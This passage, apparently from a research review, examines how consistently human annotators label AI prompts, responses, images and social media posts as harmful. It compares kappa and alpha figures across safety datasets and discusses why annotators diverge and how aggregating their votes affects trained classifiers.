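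Annotators could assign more than one kind of harm to the same post. For example, a post claiming that a secret plot had stolen the election could count as conspiracy, speculation and sensationalism. Low agreement here must therefore come from different answers to the same yes-or-no question, rather than from a forced choice between overlapping kinds, as with the loan message. Agreement may have been highest for conspiracy because readers can point to a secret plot, whereas judgments of sensationalism and speculation depend on how much exaggeration or missing evidence a reader will tolerate.

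*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in social media videos, found similar differences. Two teams labelled types of sexist and non-sexist content, and the study measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa. Among the non-sexist types, counter-speech had the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.55 in one part of the data and 0.39 in the other. Kappas for irony and humour, which the study divided into sexist and non-sexist forms, ranged from about zero, which means almost no agreement beyond chance, to 0.42. An earlier project had reached 0.50 on the broad question of whether a video was sexist, so agreement on the narrow category of counter-speech was about as high as on that broad label.

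## Agreement on the safety of AI prompts and responses

Most AI safety datasets report how well annotators agreed on whether an item was harmful, but few report how well they agreed on the kind of harm. Datasets of posts and videos have much the same gap. In this section, the top level is whether an item is harmful or safe, and the narrow level is the kind of harm.

### Early datasets

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presented DiaSafety, a collection of about 11,500 short exchanges in which any harm in the reply depends on the context, as when someone answers a racist remark with "I think so." For three kinds of harm, three Mechanical Turk workers marked each exchange safe or unsafe. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for replies that offend the user, 0.36 for biased opinions about social groups, and 0.24 for replies that ignore a risk to the user's health,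 such as a flippant answer to a question about suicide.

Sun and colleagues ran a separate annotation task for each kind of harm, so these figures don't measure agreement on the choice of category, which the paper doesn't report. Someone working on offensive replies, for example, never had to decide whether "biased opinion" fitted better. Two other kinds, medical advice from an unqualified chatbot and agreement with toxic remarks, have no kappa because classifiers labelled them.

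DiaSafety shows that a single yes-or-no question can be much harder for one kind of harm than for another. Prevalence probably doesn't explain the difference, because safe and unsafe replies were fairly evenly balanced for all three kinds in the final dataset. With an even split, a kappa of 0.24 means that two annotators agree on 62 per cent of exchanges, and a kappa of 0.50 means they agree on 75 per cent. The researchers excluded a sixth kind, opinions on sensitive topics, because they thought its definition varied too much between regions, cultures and individuals.

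*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, collected labels for specific kinds of harm. Crowd workers tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful replies, a practice called red-teaming. Three other workers then reviewed each of 1,000 of these conversations and chose up to two of 20 tags, such as "Hate speech & offensive language". The paper reports how often reviewers used each tag, but not how often they chose the same tag for a conversation. Reviewers often chose "Other", and the paper presents this as a sign that no fixed list is likely to be complete.

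The researchers did measure agreement on how well each attack had succeeded, using a five-point scale. Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The first rise would be expected when kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, as in the German study of sexist comments. The second suggests that attackers judged their own success differently from the reviewers. Some conversations also required specialist knowledge, since a reader who knows no chemistry can't easily tell whether instructions for making methamphetamine are dangerous or useless.

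*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test set of 1,725 prompts with responses for evaluating safety classifiers. Three annotators from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, answered three questions about each pair. Fleiss's kappa was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether the response was harmful, and 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal.

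WildGuard's taxonomy has 13 narrow categories under four broad headings, but the annotation form had no question about categories. The instructions listed the four headings only to explain what "harmful" meant. The test set's category labels exist because the researchers generated the harmful prompts to fit particular categories, so there is no measure of human agreement on them.

The higher kappa for refusals may come from the instructions, which described three forms of refusal and six forms of compliance and explained how to label ambiguous cases. For example, a response counts as compliance if the chatbot says it can't help but then does. For harm, annotators received a list of topics and were asked to use common sense about anything not on it.

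Two sets of labels with a kappa of 0.50 can also have similar totals in each category. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited another Anthropic dataset by sorting its conversations into harmful, unhelpful and acceptable. In a check on 400 of them, one set of labels had 162 harmful and 184 unhelpful conversations, and the other had 170 and 183. The paper treats the similar totals as a sign of reliability. But with these totals, a kappa of 0.50 means that about 30 per cent of the conversations got different labels. The totals were still similar because the disagreements mostly cancelled out.

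### Fourteen narrow questions behind one broad label

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked questions and a chatbot's answers against 14 kinds of harm. A question-answer pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk of any of these harms. Annotators could mark several kinds, so they could have put the loan message under both privacy violation and non-violent unethical behaviour, which includes harassment. The larger version of the dataset has 99,734 different question-answer pairs, averaging 3.34 annotations each.

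Annotators agreed on whether an item was safe or unsafe 81.68 per cent of the time. About 55 per cent of the labels were "unsafe", so chance alone would give about 51 per cent agreement. If the published rate is the share of annotator pairs whose labels matched, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.63.

The paper gives no agreement figure for the 14 kinds of harm. Agreement on the exact set of kinds can't be higher than the 81.68 per cent agreement on the broad label, because the broad label follows from the narrow ones. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the labels for discrimination and hate speech, but this measures how much the two labels occur together, not how consistently different people apply them.

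Researchers could probably calculate the missing figure for conditional agreement from the released dataset. It has 333,963 entries for its 99,734 pairs, so it seems to keep each annotator's labels separately, which the calculation requires.

The early weeks of the project offer some evidence that overall safety is harder to agree on than narrow categories of harm. At first, Ji and colleagues asked annotators for one overall judgment of safety. The annotators' answers differed so much from the researchers' that the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. The two groups disagreed especially about whether an answer is harmful just because it is incorrect, and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. The team then replaced the overall question with the 14 narrow ones, and agreement with the researchers rose by about 15 per cent.

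This result complicates the premise, because annotators became more consistent on the broad question when they answered narrow ones first. Over two months, their agreement with the researchers rose from between 60 and 70 per cent to about 90 per cent, and Ji and colleagues attribute a significant part of that rise to the new questions. But this wasn't a controlled comparison, since the annotators were also gaining experience and their own queries reached the research team almost daily.

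A contractor selected these 70 annotators from about 200 candidates, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90 per cent of a test. They therefore already largely shared the researchers' view of harm, and people chosen at random would probably agree less than 81.68 per cent of the time.

Even this group found it hard to compare degrees of harm. When they ranked answers to the same question by harmlessness, they agreed 60.91 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. They had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, which decided some comparisons in advance, so agreement on the rest may have been lower.

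### Large crowds and expert labels

Three labels per item give little information about how divided people are. If 60 per cent of all possible annotators would call a response unsafe, the majority of three chosen at random would still call it safe 35 per cent of the time. With 101 annotators, this would happen only about 2 per cent of the time.

The DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) takes this approach by having a large and diverse pool of people rate the same chatbot conversations on many safety questions. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) compared how more than 100 crowd raters and experts in trust and safety labelled the same 350 conversations between people and chatbots. Trust and safety is the field that deals with harmful content and behaviour online.

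Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the disagreements, because they followed patterns in the structure of the conversations, their content and the reasons behind the ratings. The choice of raters is also unlikely to explain cases where the majority of such a large crowd disagrees with the expert label. The two groups may be applying different standards, or one may have noticed something the other missed.

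Homan and colleagues therefore argue against automatically treating the expert label as correct, and discuss when to rely on each group. They point out that people's understanding of safety depends partly on their identity, on public opinion and on how they interpret the law. Demographic models of disagreement start from the same idea. However, Homan and colleagues compare the crowd with experts, and don't establish whether either group agreed more on broad labels than on narrow ones.

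### Confirming a proposed category

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, comes closer to measuring conditional agreement. Two annotators labelled the same sample of prompts. Both judged 291 prompts harmful, and for 274 of these (94.2 per cent) they also agreed on whether to accept or reject the category already proposed, with a kappa of 0.84. Kappas for everything the researchers measured were between 0.82 and 0.89.

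But accepting a category is easier than choosing one. Two annotators might both accept "harassment" for the loan message even if one would have chosen "non-violent crime" without the suggestion. According to the paper, the 17 disagreements are about whether a proposed category was acceptable, not cases where two people chose different categories.

A kappa of 0.84 with 94.2 per cent agreement implies that each annotator rejected the suggested category for roughly a quarter of the prompts, assuming that rejection was the less common answer. Both would then have rejected it for about 60 prompts. These count as agreements, although the annotators might have wanted different replacements. The kappa therefore probably overstates how much they would have agreed if they had chosen categories unaided.

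### When the topic is easier than the harm

Annotators for *DisaBench* agreed more on which type of disability a prompt concerned (0.86) than on its harmfulness (0.63), the opposite of what the premise predicts. The wording often makes the type of disability clear. A prompt such as "I'm blind, how do I cook a fried egg?" is about vision, but its harmfulness depends on how a chatbot might reply, for example by telling the user to touch the hot pan.

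Agreement was lower still on the chatbots' responses. Kim and colleagues collected 525 responses from three models and had two of the annotators judge each harmful or safe. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31. At least one annotator called about 210 responses harmful, but both did so for only about 67 of these, or about a third, and they disagreed on the other 143.

Kappa was lowest for responses to prompts about pity (0.09) and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters; 0.18). It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. As in DiaSafety, these figures measure agreement within each category on whether a response was harmful or safe. The prompt writers had already fixed the categories, so *DisaBench* does not measure how well annotators agree on the kind of harm.

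The very low kappas for pity and erasure are also based on only 33 and 30 responses respectively, so a few different labels could change them considerably. Annotators disagreed most often about denial of human rights and advice about identity, where they gave different labels to 33 per cent of responses. They disagreed less often about pity and erasure, but the kappas were lower, probably because annotators seldom found harm in those categories and chance agreement was high.

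Lack of expertise doesn't explain the low agreement. The annotators had experience in accessibility, inclusive design or red-teaming and, as a group, lived experience of several kinds of disability. They included the paper's own authors, who had helped write the taxonomy. Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people themselves disagree about what counts as pity or erasure. They note that the same guidelines produced good agreement on physical harm, but guidelines can be clear about one category and vague about another.

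*DisaBench* also shows that a label on a prompt can't replace a label on the response. The annotators' severity ratings for the prompts explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in whether responses were harmful. Prompts with the highest possible rating led to harmful responses 17 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for prompts rated 3.8 out of 5. Datasets such as WildGuard take their categories from the prompts, so they provide little information about what kind of harm people would find in the responses.

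### Ratings of severity

Agreement on severity scales varies widely too. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of AI responses on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but by model it ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Raters disagreed most often between the two lowest points on the scale, which separate a complete refusal from a harmless reply that engages with the request, so raters who disagreed there could still both think the response harmless.

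High agreement can also result from discussion among annotators. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 among three experts who labelled items harmful, potentially harmful or safe. The researchers calculated it on items that the experts had at first given three different labels. Kappa for those first labels would be −0.5, so the 0.74 must come from later labels. The experts had held repeated discussions to align their standards, so the figure doesn't measure how well they agreed independently.

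Mishra and colleagues compared how experts and crowd raters judged images from AI image generators, each shown with its prompt. Five experts applied fixed rules and marked each item safe or unsafe. On average, 4.09 of the five gave the same answer, but an average of 3.44 would agree if they all answered by coin toss.

Crowd raters scored the same items from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Agreement among people of the same gender, ethnicity or age group was only about 0.21 to 0.29, and agreement between groups was almost as high. These figures aren't comparable with the experts' 4.09, because the crowd raters used a finer scale and reported their own perceptions.

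The finer scale leaves more room for disagreement. When 35 crowd raters scored an image generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", their ratings included every score from 0 to 4.

| Score | Raters |
|---|---|
| 0 (very safe) | 1 |
| 1 (mostly safe) | 4 |
| 2 (slightly unsafe) | 14 |
| 3 (mostly unsafe) | 10 |
| 4 (very unsafe) | 6 |

If scores of 2 or more count as unsafe, 30 of the 35 raters judged the image unsafe, and 75 per cent of pairs of raters agreed. Only 26 per cent of pairs gave exactly the same score, though many of the others differed by a single step.

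Mishra and colleagues also tested how well the crowd's scores tracked the experts' judgments for three kinds of content. They combined two measures into a single score from 0 to 1. The first is high if the share of "unsafe" labels from experts rises with each step up the crowd's scale, and the second is high if the crowd's scores separate the items that experts called unsafe from the rest. The combined score was 0.55 for sexual content, 0.38 for violence and 0.30 for bias. They attribute the low score for bias to its severity being harder to judge objectively. In the YouTube study, too, the crowd came closest to the trained students on sexual content.

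### The datasets compared

The table lists the figures for independent labels. "Not asked" means that annotators did not make that judgment, even if the dataset has a label for it.

| Study | Who labelled | Index | Harmful or safe | Kind of harm | Degree of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3 crowd annotators per item | Kappa | 0.24 to 0.50, depending on the kind | Not asked | Not asked |
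| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | 3 crowd reviewers per item | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 (attack succeeded or failed) | Asked, agreement not reported | 0.32 (with the attacker's own rating) |
| Ji and colleagues | About 3.3 screened contract workers per item | Raw agreement | 81.68% | Asked, agreement not reported | 60.91% (ranking of answers) |
| Rao and colleagues | 3 crowd annotators per item | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 for prompts, 0.50 for responses | Not asked | Not asked |
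| *Beyond the Safety Bundle* | 2 annotators per item | Cohen's kappa | 0.50 (with "unhelpful" as a third option) | Not asked | Not asked |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | 17 participants | Krippendorff's alpha | Not asked | Not asked | 0.80 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 5 experts per item, and a crowd | Average majority for experts, in-group agreement for the crowd | 4.09 of 5 experts | Not asked | 0.21 to 0.29 (crowd) |
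| *SalamahBench* | 2 annotators per item | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 to 0.89 across all outcomes | 0.84 (accepting or rejecting a proposed category) | Not asked |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 experts per prompt, 2 per response | Alpha for prompts, Cohen's kappa for responses | 0.31 for responses | Not asked | 0.63 for harmfulness of prompts, 0.43 to 0.56 for severity |

Almost none of these datasets report agreement on the kind of harm, so for most of them the assumption that annotators agree less on narrow categories than on broad ones is untested. *ArabicDialectSafety* reports agreement at both levels, and it is only slightly lower for the narrow categories.

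Agreement on whether a prompt or response is harmful or safe varies widely from one dataset to another, even though the question seems the same each time. The datasets can't be ranked exactly because they differ in agreement index, annotators and items. But DiaSafety and *DisaBench* each used one procedure throughout, and agreement still depended heavily on the kind of harm. Users of these labels can't assume that "unsafe" is reliable merely because it is the broadest category, especially for responses that express pity or overlook a risk to someone's health.

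## Why annotators diverge, and which causes can be removed

The fourth premise is that low agreement makes a label unreliable. Whether it also makes the label bad depends on why the annotators disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes. In an operational failure, an annotator misunderstands the task or makes a mistake. In policy ambiguity, the written definition does not settle the case, so annotators interpret it differently. In value pluralism, annotators hold different standards of what is harmful. Better training can fix an operational failure and clearer wording can fix an ambiguity, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count.

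### Inferring an annotator's rules

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot report their own reasons accurately. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone. They start with a list of things a conversation can contain, such as a weapon, a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject, and a language model marks which ones appear in each conversation. An algorithm then searches for short rules of the form "unsafe if the conversation contains A and B" that reproduce one annotator's labels. A conversation that triggers no rule counts as safe. Because everyone's rules draw on the same list, the researchers can compare two annotators by subtracting one's rules from the other's.

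They tested the method on artificial annotators with known differences. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules differed in the same way. The rules are only approximate, though. When five language models served as annotators, the rules predicted between 71 and 83 per cent of the labels.

The researchers then used 350 conversations from DICES, each rated by 123 people, to compare each person's rules with rules inferred from expert labels. Some annotators marked harmless replies unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge only the reply. The researchers class this as an operational failure. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy did not say whether changing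 the subject was enough, so this counts as policy ambiguity.

The researchers looked for value pluralism by comparing the majority labels of different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds kindly and then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

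The last two examples involve almost the same behaviour. The researchers treat disagreement about a chatbot that changes the subject as ambiguity when individuals differ from the experts, and as pluralism when age groups differ from each other. The rules show what annotators disagree about, but the researchers have to supply the cause. They acknowledge this, and also that ambiguity and pluralism are hard to separate because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. The operational failure is uncertain too, since someone who thinks a chatbot should not chat pleasantly with a racist could produce the same labels as someone who forgot which message to judge. Repeating the instruction and seeing who changes their answers would help to distinguish these two explanations.

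*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes collecting more direct evidence by having annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. Most projects don't keep this information. If two people cite the same guideline but choose different labels, its wording is probably unclear. If one of them cites an irrelevant guideline, that person probably needs more training. But an annotator can pick a label first and then find a guideline to justify it.

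Free comments are another source of evidence. In *Just a strange pic*, 637 people rated 1,000 AI-made images, each shown with its prompt, and left 5,372 comments. Many comments judged the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to focus on the image. One annotator called an image harmless but its prompt harmful. Other annotators treated a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain, though the instructions did not mention image quality. The first problem looks like an operational failure and the second like an ambiguity. A third of the annotators left no comments, so it is unknown how common either problem was.

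### When two labels are both right

Overlapping categories can produce disagreement even when annotators share the same values and understand the task. Suppose the three people who read the loan message all think it fits harassment, non-violent crime and violation of privacy equally well. If each has to choose just one of these labels and does so at random, any two of them will match a third of the time. If they instead answer yes or no for each category, they will match every time.

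A form that accepted only one reason could easily have produced similar disagreement over one of the AI images, which came from a prompt about a secretary sitting on a table. *Just a strange pic* reports 19 votes for "sexual", 18 for "stereotype", four for "not harmful" and one for "violent". That makes 42 votes, and about 32 people rated each image on average, so some of them evidently gave more than one reason. If 32 people rated this one, and the four who found it harmless gave no other reason, at least nine chose both "sexual" and "stereotype". With only one choice allowed, the other 28 people could have split evenly between the two. Pairs of them would then have matched slightly less than half the time, as if they disagreed about what was wrong with the picture.

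Annotators can also agree on one category when the content fits more than one. Their comments suggest that nudity often outweighed stereotypes or violence, probably because nudity is easier to recognise. Two annotators who both choose "sexual" may each have noticed a stereotype and left it out.

The study suggests asking for a primary and a secondary label. This would recover some of the missing information, but annotators could still disagree about which harm comes first. Allowing several labels may not be enough either, since Berlin and Swanda's annotators could choose several and still picked one. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for every category removes the forced choice but takes much more work per item. It also does not guarantee agreement. Wang and colleagues' annotators answered separate questions about election posts and still agreed poorly on most of them.

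### How much identity and values explain

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 96 raters in the United States, 61 called the reply unsafe. The share was 70 per cent among the 23 Black raters and 36 per cent among the 25 White raters. Whether a majority calls the reply unsafe could therefore depend on whom the researchers recruit.

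Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, looked for such differences in 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations. They used multilevel models to estimate how readily each rater chose "unsafe", how often each conversation received that label, and the effects of race, gender, age and education. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race mattered mainly in combination with other factors. South Asian women, for example, were more likely than White raters to choose "unsafe", and East Asian women were less likely.

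Some of the estimates are very uncertain. Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were about three times as likely as White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, but the study had only ten Indigenous raters, and the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 16 times.

Some of these differences may come from missing cultural context rather than from values. Nearly all the South Asian raters were in India, and the South Asian women may not have known the references in some of the conversations on which they differed most from everyone else. Explaining an unfamiliar reference might remove that kind of disagreement.

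Adding demographics barely improved the models' overall fit, raising the share of variance explained from 0.588 to 0.604. The simpler model already had a separate estimate for each rater, which includes any effect of that person's background, so the small gain does not show that identity is unimportant. Knowing a rater's race, gender, age and education just adds little once their general readiness to say "unsafe" is known.

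A more direct test is whether people with the same background agree with each other. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 104 of the DICES raters, using Krippendorff's alpha for agreement within each group and a similar measure for agreement between that group and everyone else.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 |
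| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Black raters | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Agreement was low even within identity groups, so identity did not cause most of the disagreement. Latine women agreed with one another more than any other group did, at only 0.238, and Asian women agreed less with one another than with people outside their group. Recruiting annotators from a single group would therefore not have produced reliable labels, although it could have changed which label was most common.

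Measuring people's values directly does not explain much more. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. They also gave the participants questionnaires on values, moral judgment and empathy.

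Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Participants' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model included interactions between traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

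Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data was between prompts, which left little for traits to explain. Still, much of the difference between individuals remains unexplained. Some of it may come from values that the questionnaires missed, and some from how people use the scale, since one person's 40 can mean the same as another's 60. Participants rated only how harmful each prompt was, so the study does not show whether values affect which kind of harm people choose.

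Annotators in the image study rated separately how harmful each picture was to themselves and how harmful it would be to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave average ratings of 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women gave 0.98 and 1.21. The difference between the two ratings was larger for men than for women, and larger for White annotators than for Black ones. The question "Is this harmful?" does not specify to whom, so two people with the same opinions could answer it differently. Some apparent differences in values may therefore come from how the question is worded.

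The researchers also used a language model to identify moral concerns in the comments. Agreement was slightly lower where comments expressed care for others or concerns about purity, a moral theme related to disgust. But on Reddit posts labelled by people, the model's F1 score was only 0.54 for care and 0.24 for purity, so the purity result in particular is weak evidence.

Political views predicted labels in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a study of 109 crowd workers by Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues. The workers labelled tweets sent to women in public life as hate speech or not. Left-leaning workers matched the experts' labels 70 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for centrists and 63 per cent for right-leaning workers. Right-leaning workers marked 42 per cent of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers 29 per cent. If right-leaning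 workers simply had a higher threshold, they would be expected to mark fewer. Workers spent about 14 seconds on each tweet, and marking nothing as hate speech would have matched the experts on 64 per cent of the full set, so careless answering may explain part of the pattern.

### Definitions and detailed guidelines

Giving annotators a short definition of an ambiguous term seems to do little to improve agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Twenty-five saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

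Seeing the definition changed people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33 per cent of the tweets, compared with 18 per cent among those who did not. They also gave almost the same answers when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it. Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly brought their own opinions into line with the definition. People still disagreed about which tweets it covered. Even the researchers, who knew the definitions, reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets.

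Detailed guidelines work much better. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
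| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Chance agreement was about 0.7 in all three groups, so the higher kappa does not come from a change in how often people used each label. Because the groups were random, this is strong evidence that the guidelines caused the difference. The breadth of a category also predicts agreement poorly, since the question was equally broad for everyone and kappa still ranged from 0.15 to 0.78.

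Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive annotation, which records what annotators believe, and the last prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines need work, so low agreement is a reason to distrust the labels. In descriptive annotation, as with Mishra and colleagues' crowd raters, low agreement may reflect different views. The fourth premise therefore gives a reason to reject labels only when the annotators were supposed to apply a common standard. WildGuard's instructions mixed the two approaches by combining a list of topics with an appeal to common sense, so it is hard to know whether a disagreement between its annotators means that one of them made a mistake.

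Detailed guidelines can hide a real dispute about values. The people who reached a kappa of 0.78 came from the same pool as those who reached 0.20, so their private opinions about the posts were presumably just as varied. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other crowd workers. One followed the task's rules on hate speech but doubted that everything they covered was hate speech. Another avoided personal judgment because clients might refuse to pay for it. High agreement between such workers shows that they can apply the policy, but not that they think it is right.

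Written guidelines at least let other people read and challenge the chosen standard. But Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a standard can leave out the views of minorities. Guidelines also can't cover every case, even at the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators used.

### Screening annotators

Careful selection and training can also make narrow labels reliable. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning that AI models write before answering harmful requests. Annotators gave each sentence one of 16 labels for what it did, such as breaking a harmful task into steps. The labels describe behaviour rather than harm, but many are as narrow and easy to confuse as fine-grained harm categories. Twelve candidates took a test that concentrated on similar labels, and the eight who scored above 60 per cent were selected. They labelled in two groups of four, with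 a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on 359 sentences and 0.80 on another 332.

These figures are higher than many of those for the simple choice between safe and unsafe. Clear rules for telling similar labels apart probably helped. For example, when a model notes that an activity is illegal, the sentence counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it goes on to help. An annotator can choose between these labels by reading further, without deciding how bad the activity is.

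There are two reasons to be cautious about this agreement. Kakkar and colleagues had developed the labels by reviewing 691 sentences from 13 pieces of reasoning, and the annotators' two sets have the same totals. If these were the same sentences, the definitions would fit them unusually well. The researchers also had no unscreened group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from screening the annotators with the test.

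Screening makes annotators less independent, because it selects people who already read the categories as the researchers do. Suppose 60 per cent of people think it is unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject and 40 per cent think it is safe. Two people chosen at random will agree on such a reply 52 per cent of the time. If an entry test admits only people who answer "safe", they will always agree, although most people think the reply is unsafe. The same problem affects *BeaverTails*, which also used an entry test.

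A test used to select annotators may exclude people for their values if it asks what is harmful. This is less of a concern for labels such as those in *HarmThoughts*, where a wrong answer often means that the candidate misread a definition. Reporting how the rejected candidates answered would show whether they misread definitions or were excluded for their values.

### Merging categories

When annotators cannot tell two categories apart, researchers can merge them. WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, divides word meanings so finely that annotators often disagree about which applies. Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *OntoNotes*, therefore grouped related meanings by hand, aiming for 90 per cent agreement. The three lexicographers in the 2026 study of word meanings also agreed much more often once the researchers merged closely related meanings.

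Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, so a project can reach any raw agreement target by merging enough of them, at the extreme until only one is left. Chance-corrected agreement is a better guide to when to stop merging.

Merging also discards detail, and how much this matters depends on how the labels are used. Snow, Prakash and colleagues (2007) note in *Learning to Merge Word Senses* that different language programs need different levels of detail, and the same is true of harm labels. A safety filter may not need to tell harassment from blackmail, but a company that counts cases of harassment does. Merging child sexual abuse material with other sexual content would be worse, because some countries, including the United States, require platforms to report the abuse material.

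Merging categories may sometimes be unnecessary. Brown, Rood and Palmer raise the possibility that annotators struggle because they face too many word meanings at once, not because the meanings are too similar. If so, showing fewer at a time could improve agreement without losing detail. Harm annotation can do this by asking for a broad category first and then listing only the kinds inside it, as in the three levels of the sexism dataset EDOS.

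Merging categories cannot resolve disagreement about whether an item is harmful at all. In the second part of their study, Hettiachchi and colleagues had the crowd workers sort tweets into five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". Alpha was 0.086, and it rose only to 0.161 when the five kinds were merged into one. This is one of the few studies to report agreement on the same labels at both levels, and the higher agreement at the broad level is consistent with the third premise.

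## What divergence does to trained classifiers

The fifth premise is that unreliable labels damage the classifiers trained on them and the audits that rely on them. The damage to classifiers depends on how a project combines several votes into one training label and on whether the annotators err in the same direction.

### From three votes to one label

Suppose three annotators each choose one of four kinds of harm for a response. Each independently picks the right kind with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, so each wrong kind has a probability of 0.133. The majority vote is right if at least two of them pick the right kind:

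3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

The same formula gives a probability of 0.049 for each of the three wrong kinds. The vote is therefore right 65 per cent of the time and wrong 15 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent, all three annotators choose different kinds, so no kind has a majority.

A single annotator would be right 60 per cent of the time, so the vote adds little accuracy and mostly turns wrong answers into ties. With five annotators, the right kind would get the most votes 73 per cent of the time. If the four kinds are equally common, these annotators have a kappa of about 0.22, close to that of Wang and colleagues' crowd on sensationalism and speculation.

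These figures assume that mistakes are spread evenly. If every annotator who missed the right category chose the same neighbouring one, such as harassment instead of blackmail, there would be no ties and the vote would be wrong 35 per cent of the time.

### Settling ties

When three annotators choose three different kinds, the right one is among them 93 per cent of the time in this example. Picking one of the three at random would make 71 per cent of all the final labels right. Dropping the ties would make 82 per cent of the remaining labels right, but it would also remove a fifth of the training items, probably the most useful ones. In EDOS, experts decided such cases, so the labels for the hardest posts depended on the judgement of a few people.

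Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, broke ties at random when counting the main kind of harm in their dataset of 34,248 prompts and chatbot conversations. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, trained safety classifiers on prompts from the same dataset. They took a majority vote on safe versus unsafe and counted a tie as unsafe.

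The rule for breaking ties can matter a great deal when the number of votes is even. Suppose 40 per cent of all possible annotators would call a prompt unsafe, and four of them vote. At least two will vote "unsafe" 52 per cent of the time, but at least three will do so only 18 per cent of the time. If ties count as unsafe, a prompt that most annotators would consider safe is more likely than not to be labelled unsafe in the training data. A classifier trained on many such prompts learns to block contested material. The owner of a filter may want that, but it is a policy choice, and users cannot tell from the published classifier who made it.

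Ghosh and colleagues resolved another kind of doubt in the opposite direction, by treating ambiguous items as safe. Their annotators could mark such items "Needs Caution", and this was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people had labelled. Under this rule, 52 per cent of the items were unsafe. Counting the "Needs Caution" items as unsafe would have raised the share to 65 per cent. The researchers left this stricter version for future work, so its effect on the classifier is unknown.

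### Random and systematic error

A classifier learns from many similar items, so it can tolerate labelling mistakes that are spread across different categories. If 65 per cent of harassing messages are labelled correctly and the rest carry a mixture of other labels, "harassment" is still the best prediction for a new harassing message, and more data makes that pattern clearer. But if annotators make the same mistake on the same sort of item, the classifier learns that mistake, and more data reinforces it.

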